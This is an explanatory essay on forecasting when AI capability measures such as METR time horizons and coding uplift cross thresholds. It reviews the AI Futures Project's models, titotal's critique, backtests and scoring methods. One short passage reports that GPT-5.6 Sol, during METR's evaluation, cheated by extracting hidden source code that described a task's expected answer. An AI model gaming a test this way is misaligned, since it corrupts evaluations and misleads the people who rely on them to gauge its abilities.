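Lifland's median required horizon is 80 times Jurkovic's. This adds 28 months to the forecast if every doubling takes the same time, but less than eight if each doubling is faster than the last. The accelerating curve becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028, so it reaches every threshold by then. Lifland's very wide range for the required horizon therefore hardly widens the range of dates in the 45% of runs that use this curve.

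One forecaster raised the requirement from six months to 10 years to allow for the difference between tests and real work. This 20-fold increase adds 4.3 doublings, which take 19 months at a steady pace.

### titotal's critique and the replies

In mid-2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the simulation and its code. Its main objection was to the accelerating curve, which becomes infinite on the same date whatever the starting horizon or threshold. A reader who lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got a median of 2035.

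Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon so far should also give acceleration a lower probability, because the case for it is stronger at long horizons. In his May 2025 revision of the model, only 25% of runs accelerate from the start, and the rest become more likely to accelerate as the horizon grows. titotal objected that about 90% of the new runs still accelerate eventually. In the runs that start accelerating later, the recent speed-up in METR's data can't be evidence for the accelerating curve, because those runs are still growing exponentially today.

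titotal also objected that the 10% reduction per doubling was a fixed number with little justification. Lifland made it uncertain, which moved his median by only about a month. His list of changes does not include uncertainty about the starting horizon, another of titotal's complaints. If that horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by up to one doubling time, or 4.5 months.

One original argument for acceleration was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this supports the opposite conclusion. If companies held older models longer before release, those capabilities existed earlier than the chart shows, and the real gaps between models were longer. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

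A further objection concerned how much AI speeds up research. When titotal ran the simulation backwards, it implied that algorithmic progress in 2022 was only about 0.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made such progress 3–30% faster. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported an error in this part of the code. Write m₀ for the current speed-up, m₁ for the speed-up when the superhuman coder arrives, and x for the share of the distance covered. They had intended

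speed-up = 1 + (m₀ − 1) · ((m₁ − 1)/(m₀ − 1))^x

but the code calculated m₀ · (m₁/m₀)^x. With m₀ = 1.1 and m₁ = 8.5, the halfway value is 1.87 with the intended formula and 3.06 with the code. Correcting the error moves the median about nine months later. It also seems to answer titotal's objection about 2022, because the intended formula approaches 1 when run backwards, while the one in the code falls below it. That link is an inference from the formulas.

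titotal also found that the simulation had not produced a widely shared chart of the AI 2027 forecast, whose doublings shortened by 15% instead of 10%. Lifland compared the chart with actual runs and agreed that it wasn't representative.

Lifland preferred a second model, "benchmarks and gaps", which starts from the date when AI systems reach the top human level on a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the months needed to overcome remaining difficulties, such as large codebases and vague instructions. The write-up includes a curve fitted to past scores on those tasks, but titotal found that the code never uses the curve, because each forecaster enters a range of dates directly. Lifland answered that the curve had informed those ranges.

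The underlying disagreement was about how much a complex model can learn from so few data points. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's horizons. Both matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Lifland and Jurkovic later added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they consider unavoidable because the evidence is too limited to extrapolate conclusively.

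Lifland's revision supports titotal's concern. In May 2025, the median date from his time-horizon simulation moved 18 months later, to February 2029, mostly because he changed the model's structure. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research, accounted for about 13 months. The simulation is useful for showing which assumptions produce an early date, but its range of dates does not account for the possibility that its structure is wrong.

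### The AI Futures Project's later model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the simulation with a model that relates time horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in software. The forecaster chooses the horizon needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. The model calculates how much effective compute the trend needs to reach that horizon, then when a company will have that much. A shortage of chips can therefore delay the date even if the relationship between compute and capability stays the same.

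The project said the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, mainly because AI speeds up research less before that point in the new model. The forecast date still depends heavily on the shape of the trend. A reader who replaced the model's accelerating growth with steady doublings per unit of progress got 2042.

#### April 2026: a faster slope and a lower threshold

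The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought the dates forward again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months and the required 80% horizon from three years to one. The shorter horizon removes 1.58 doublings, which brings the date forward by about 6 months at the new pace. The faster pace has a larger effect, about 16 months, because three working years are 11 doublings away from an 80% horizon of about 3 hours and each doubling takes 1.5 months less. Together these changes would shift the date by about 22 months if every doubling took the same time. His median moved by about 18 months, which is plausible because the model's later doublings are shorter.

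He lowered the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and the model's measured horizon also contributed to the shorter doubling time. If Opus 4.6 was unusually good for its release date, both revisions moved the forecast earlier partly for that same reason. This overlap is inferred from the reasons given in the update, and both revisions may still be right.

#### August 2026: coding uplift

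In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They preferred it to time horizon because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs or whether any finite horizon is enough. In the simplest version of their method, uplift minus one grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. Subtracting one makes the result sensitive to small errors in the estimate of current uplift. The date moves 5 months later if current uplift is 1.5, and almost two years later if it is 1.04, which he considered a rough lower bound.

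The doubling time rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But Claude Mythos was ahead of the company's long-term trend, so the calculation used the later date at which the trend would reach its level. This lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. The adjustment is reasonable if Mythos's lead is temporary, but if the lead lasts, part of the apparent slowdown comes from the adjustment itself. Starting from an uplift of 2, the threshold is crossed after about 8 months with a doubling time of two months, and after about 15 with one of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months, partly in deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

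The August forecasts also draw on company revenue and the older time-horizon method. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for each method and the same model of research progress converted them into dates. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly chose them before seeing the results.

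These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of the actual date would have to allow for deliberate slowdowns, so it could be later.

#### November 2026: a new estimate of the pace

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

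On 10 November 2026, the end of 2028 was almost 26 months away. If progress toward the milestone goes twice as fast as Kokotajlo had assumed, the remaining time halves and the date becomes December 2027. Speed-ups of 1.3 to 3 times, a range that would not have surprised METR, give dates from July 2028 to July 2027. This rough calculation somewhat exaggerates the change, because his August forecast already included some acceleration from AI.

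Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, partly because small changes in acceleration can shift the date a lot. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report leaves out too much evidence. Cotra, who works at METR, also wants much more evidence, and better evidence. The new dates therefore depend heavily on a single estimate of the pace at one company.

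### Forecasts with a constant chance

A forecaster can also treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Tom Davidson took this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in his report on semi-informative priors, which Open Philanthropy published in 2021. He started the trials in 1956, around the beginning of AI as a research field. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance in the next year after n failures is

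1/(300 + n)

Each year without success is evidence that the unknown annual chance is low, so the estimate falls over time. After the 65 years from 1956 to 2020, the estimated chance of success in the next year is 1 in 365. The chance of success in the next 16 years, by the end of 2036, is 16/380, or about 4%.

If a measure is rising towards a threshold, the chance of crossing should increase instead. Suppose the forecaster in the running example knows only that none of the last 36 monthly observations reached 167 hours. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic version of Davidson's method, gives a 1 in 38 chance of a crossing next month. Because the rule doesn't account for how close the observations came to 167 hours, it gives a 26% chance of a crossing by month 13 and 30% by month 16, whereas the trend and its scatter give 60% and 99.6%.

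Davidson also counted trials in research effort and in the computing power used for AI, where each equal percentage rise is one trial. This brings part of the trend back into the forecast. As an illustration, suppose computing power grows three times as fast after 2020 as before, measured in factors of ten per year. Each later year then counts as three trials, so the 16 years contain 48 trials. With the same starting chance, the probability of success by the end of 2036 rises from 4% to 12%. Davidson's central estimate, which combined several ways of counting, was about 8%.

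Counting trials in compute instead of years helps only when compute's percentage growth rate changes, because at a constant rate both methods give the same probabilities. With either method, the chance of success per trial falls after every failure.

Erdil's probability distribution for the compute requirement, spread evenly over 15 factors of ten, behaves differently because it has an upper limit. Each factor of ten that passes without success makes success in the next one more likely, so the chance rises from 1 in 15 at the start to 1 in 3 after 12 failures. Neither approach uses measured capability, although in 2021 Davidson had no time-horizon series to extend.

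### Do these forecasts suffer from trend-removal bias?

METR, Malo and colleagues, and the AI Futures Project all extend a trend to the threshold, so none makes the classic error of subtracting the trend and failing to add it back. The first two fit their lines only to leading models, so the lines already include some lucky results. They don't add scatter on top, so they count that luck only once. Forecasts that assume a constant chance per year of reaching the milestone come closest to the classic error, because they treat a period of rapid change as a series of identical trials.

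The trend forecasts make related choices about how to treat deviations. The table compares the effects of these choices with those of changing the slope and the threshold. The effect of starting the fit in 2019 comes directly from Malo and colleagues' dates, and the other effect sizes are inferred from published inputs.

| Choice | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| METR reports the trend crossing instead of the first crossing | about 3 months too early |
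| Malo and colleagues leave out a 17.4-hour horizon | about 3 months too late, if that lead lasts |
| METR's line runs below o3 | about 6 months too late, if o3's lead lasts |
| The August update adjusts for Mythos being ahead of trend | up to 7 months too late, if that lead lasts |
| Kokotajlo cuts the required horizon from 3 years to 1 | 6 months earlier |
| Malo and colleagues start the fit in 2019 instead of 2023 | 14 months later |
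| Kokotajlo cuts the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months | about 16 months earlier |
| Lifland's required horizon replaces Jurkovic's, with steady doublings | 28 months later |

For distant milestones, the slope and the threshold usually matter more than how a forecast treats deviations from the trend. Naam objects that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real tasks. That objection concerns the threshold, so correcting for scatter would not address it.

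When a threshold is near, the forecast date can depend on how the forecaster treats deviations from the trend. Malo and colleagues' trend line reaches 40 hours around December 2026, two months after they published it. If the model they left out has a lasting lead, the crossing moves about three months earlier, to September, before their paper appeared.

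## Checking a crossing-date forecast against outcomes

A forecaster can test a method before its forecast dates arrive by backtesting it on old data. The forecaster picks a past date, sets aside everything published since, refits the trend and forecasts when the series will reach the next few thresholds. Comparing the forecast dates with the actual crossings shows how far off the method would have been. The forecaster also has to choose the fitting window and the curve again using only the old data, because choosing them with hindsight lets later data influence the forecast.

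Farmer and Lafond could repeat such a test thousands of times on 53 technologies. The time-horizon record is a single short series, so a backtest on it gives only a few outcomes, and they overlap.

### A forecast from February 2025

METR estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. A forecaster could then have defended either of two doubling times. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since 2019. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also noted in its original report that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, although only six data points supported this.

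A 60-minute time horizon that doubles every seven months would grow to 3.6 hours over the 13 months to March 2026, or to 9.5 hours if it doubled every four months. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which would require a doubling every 3.25 months or less. Extending the forecast to April, the release month that Malo and colleagues use, raises the two figures to 4.0 and 11.3 hours, which are still too low.

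This comparison is strong evidence against steady seven-month doublings, since their forecast of 3.6 hours is far below METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The four-month forecast lies inside the interval, but the comparison can't establish the correct doubling time, because one exceptional model at the end would look the same as a lasting change in slope. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated about sixfold growth in the nine months after its original paper, or one doubling every 3.5 months. That estimate predates Mythos, so Mythos isn't the only evidence for a speed-up.

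Comparing dates for several thresholds is more informative than a single comparison of levels. The table uses the date METR added each model to its tracker.

| Threshold | 7-month doubling | 4-month doubling | First published crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | September 2025 | June 2025 | August 2025 (GPT-5) |
| 4 hours | April 2026 | October 2025 | December 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 8 hours | November 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
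| 16 hours | June 2027 | June 2026 | May 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The seven-month forecasts were late by 1, 4, 9 and 13 months. An error that grows the further ahead a forecast looks suggests that the slope was wrong, rather than the starting level. The four-month forecasts were never off by more than two months, but their errors drifted from two months early to one month late. All the forecasts share one starting point and each new model builds on earlier ones, so the four-month forecasts' four successes aren't independent.

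A method that dated the software thresholds well could still be years off for a threshold that depends on other kinds of work, such as the judgement needed to design useful AI evaluations. METR's November 2026 round included a task in which models designed new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

### The trend before coding agents

In a more formal check, Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the leading models released in 2023 and 2024, before the first preview of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, and compared its predictions with later models. All eight later leading models had longer 50% horizons than the trend predicted. The median ratio of observed to predicted horizon was 3.6, or 1.85 doublings. At the 129-day doubling time they found for the whole period since 2023, the median lead was about eight months.

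If the trend were correct and the eight deviations were independent and equally likely to be above or below it, all eight would be above it only once in 256 cases. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because an error in the slope would push all eight in the same direction, and a lasting improvement in early 2025 would raise every later model. The check therefore shows that the old trend line was too low, but it doesn't identify the cause.

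Nobody could have made this forecast at the end of 2024, because METR published its first time horizons in March 2025 and Malo and colleagues used the revised values available in October 2026. They warn that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result, and that it doesn't establish that progress will keep accelerating. A fit that includes the later models corrects the past error, but its own forecast has not yet been tested against later results.

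### Scoring thresholds that are still uncrossed

When someone checks a set of forecasts, some thresholds will still be uncrossed, and leaving these out makes the forecasts look too late. Suppose a forecaster makes many separate forecasts like the running example with accumulating shocks, and gets all the probabilities right. The average time to crossing is 13.5 months. After 12 months, 51% of the series have crossed, taking 8.3 months on average. Judged on those series alone, the forecasts look about five months too late.

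Statisticians call an uncrossed threshold a censored observation: the date is unknown, but it must be later than today. The logarithmic score can include both kinds of outcome. For each threshold, the forecaster receives

- log P(T = t) if the first crossing came at time t
- log P(T > now) if no crossing has happened yet

A higher total is better. In the running example, a forecast that assumes independent deviations gives a 26% chance of a first crossing in month 13, while one that assumes accumulating shocks gives about 6%. A crossing in that month would favour independent deviations by a factor of about four. The chance that the threshold is still uncrossed after 18 months is 21% with accumulating shocks and less than 0.1% with independent deviations, so that outcome would favour accumulating shocks by a factor of more than 200. A narrow forecast therefore loses much more when it is wrong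 than it gains when it is right.

A simpler method is to choose dates in advance and score the forecast probability of a crossing by each one. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the crossing has happened by that date and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. If there is no crossing by month 12, the forecast that assumes independent deviations scores 0.12, and the one that assumes accumulating shocks scores 0.26. If there is still none by month 18, they score 1.00 and 0.62 for that date, and the accumulating-shocks forecast now has the lower total, 0.88 against 1.12. Averaging over every date up to today uses all the available evidence and gives forecasters no reason to misstate their probabilities.

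Both methods need care when a series ends early. METR's original series ended in May 2026, so a forecast of when models will reach a 40-hour horizon on those tasks is censored at that date, even if it is checked later. Ordinary censoring assumes that observation stops for reasons unrelated to the outcome. METR's series stopped around the time the tasks became too easy to measure the best models, so an unobserved crossing soon afterwards is more likely than it would be under that assumption.

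### Panels and platforms

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and skilled forecasters how long the best 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. Their median forecasts were 3 to 3.5 hours. METR's figure was already 3 hours 6 minutes in May, above the lower forecast with more than seven months left. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would pass the higher forecast within another month.

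The panel's medians are closer to the older, slower trend than to the recent one. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, and its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. Reaching 3 or 3.5 hours by December would take 1.4 to 1.6 doublings, or one about every six months. The panellists may not have calculated it this way, but anyone who did would have relied on a pace that had already proved too slow for the 50% horizon.

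Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated panel's median half the time, so one median that fell below the outcome doesn't show that the panel is badly calibrated. A fairer test is how often, over many questions, outcomes exceed the panel's 90th percentiles.

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, continuously updates its median dates for general AI. A median can move later even if the model is exactly right, because time passing without a crossing rules out the early dates. The probability of a crossing by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, is easier to interpret. If forecasters use their information well, they should expect no change in that probability, on average, over the next month. Long runs of revisions in one direction, across many questions, suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly.

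The AI Futures Project has revised its forecast in both directions. In December 2025, its new model moved its dates for coding automation several years later, and its April 2026 update moved them about a year and a half earlier. A reversal of this size suggests that its published ranges were too narrow.

### When the published series changes

A crossing can also appear, disappear or change date when the publisher revises the data. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Its program penalised β², the square of each success curve's steepness, when fitting the curves, so they all came out too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is 0.32 doublings, or 1.3 months of progress at four months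 per doubling.

Such a correction also flattens the slope. For a line through two points that are two years and six doublings apart, lowering the later point by 0.32 doublings lengthens the doubling time from 4.0 to 4.2 months. In the running example, the lower level and slower growth together delay the crossing from 13.5 to 15.7 months.

METR's note also recalculates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in other ways:

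| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 12.0 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

The highest and lowest figures are 1.2 doublings apart, or nearly five months at a four-month doubling time. With three of the alternative figures, Opus 4.6 would not have crossed eight hours in February 2026, so the four-month forecast would not have matched that date exactly.

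Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and push its 50% point towards longer tasks, so counting more successes lowers the horizon. The lower result on private tasks comes mostly from a handful of public machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the lengths of the rest. According to the March note, 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

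Most of the reasonable alternatives in the note lower recent 50% horizons, and many raise 80% horizons, although METR finds that the resulting estimates generally stay within its wide intervals. Further corrections are therefore likely to delay 50% crossings more often than they advance them.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and handled cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A question about a crossing has to include a rule for whether such runs count as failures.

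Revisions affect backtests too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes, not 60. Starting from 50 minutes, the two forecasts for March 2026 are 3.0 and 7.9 hours. A strict backtest uses the values that were public at the time, so it requires dated copies of the data.

### Forecasts prompted by a record

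One high reading can pull the end of a fitted line up a long way. If people also tend to run the analysis in response to high readings, the error is no longer random and usually makes the forecast crossing date too early.

Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019) studied this problem in flood statistics in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*. In December 2015, the river Lune in northern England reached a flow of 1,740 cubic metres per second, the highest on record for any UK river. A flood this large would occur about once every 2,561 years according to a model fitted to the earlier years, but about once every 188 years when the fit included the flood itself. Engineers who redesign flood defences after such an event could therefore build them much too high.

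Barlow and colleagues studied analyses that stop as soon as one value exceeds a fixed trigger level. For independent values from an exponential distribution, they proved that estimated return levels are too high on average if the last value is included and too low if it is left out. With a trigger that one value in 100 exceeds, their formulas give errors of +17% and −5%, respectively. If the trigger is instead an estimate that changes with the data, the ordinary method has no bias in the exponential case.

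Their remedy keeps the record in the data but allows for how it got there. Let f be the probability density of an observation, F its cumulative distribution and c the trigger. The ordinary log-likelihood is the sum of log f(xᵢ) over all n observations. There are two corrected versions:

- partial conditioning: Σ log f(xᵢ) − log(1 − F(c))
- full conditioning: Σ log f(xᵢ) − log(1 − F(c)) − (n − 1) · log F(c)

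The first correction, partial conditioning, accounts for the last value having to exceed the trigger, so for that value the fit uses only the amount above the trigger. Full conditioning also accounts for all the earlier values having to stay below it. In simulations with a fixed trigger, full conditioning had the least bias. Partial conditioning usually had the smallest typical error, but its confidence intervals were too narrow. Barlow and colleagues suggest full conditioning in most cases where a large event prompted the analysis and nobody knows the exact rule.

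To apply the same idea to a capability trend, suppose the forecaster in the running example has 12 monthly observations and refits only when a result is at least two standard deviations above trend, currently 32 hours or more. The latest model measures 45 hours, and the other 11 observations lie exactly on the trend. An ordinary fit puts the crossing 9.6 months away, and a fit that omits the latest result puts it 13.5 months away. Partial conditioning gives 12.2 months, assuming the size of the scatter is known. Full conditioning gives almost the same date, because the earlier observations were unlikely to exceed the trigger.

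Barlow and colleagues did not test this application, since their theory and simulations assume no trend. When they fitted a trend to the Lune data, the 2015 flood hardly changed the slope. But they had 48 yearly values, so the last one moved the end of the fitted line only 8% of the way towards itself, compared with 29% for 12 observations. The correction also assumes independent deviations. If shocks accumulate, the record is the right starting point, but the estimated monthly growth is still too high, by about a third on average if the same trigger is applied to monthly shocks.

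Refitting on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter, avoids the problem, as long as the forecaster publishes the result even when nothing striking has happened.

### Questions to put to a crossing-date forecast

1. What exactly counts as a crossing, and does the first published value or a later revision decide?
2. Is the date a trend crossing or a first crossing by an actual measurement? If it summarises a distribution, is it the mean, the median or the most likely date?
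3. How many doublings away is the threshold, and can the current tests measure that level?
4. Which observations set the slope, and how far does the date move if the window starts a year earlier or later?
5. Does the forecast start from the trend line or from the latest model, and what evidence suggests that the gap between them will close or persist?
6. Do deviations fade or accumulate in the model, and have forecast errors in the past grown accordingly?
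7. What other curves fit the data about as well, and what dates do they give?
8. If the threshold stands for a consequence, such as automated research, what evidence links the score to it?
9. What is the probability of a crossing by the end of each of the next five years, and what is the chance that it never happens?
10. What dates would the same procedure have given a year or two ago, using only the data public then?
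11. Does the forecaster's track record include thresholds that are still uncrossed?
12. Did a striking result prompt the forecast, and what is the date without that result?
13. How far would the date move if the publisher cut the latest value by 20%?
14. What earlier dates has the forecaster given for the same milestone, and why did they change?
15. What result in the next six months would move the date by a year in either direction?
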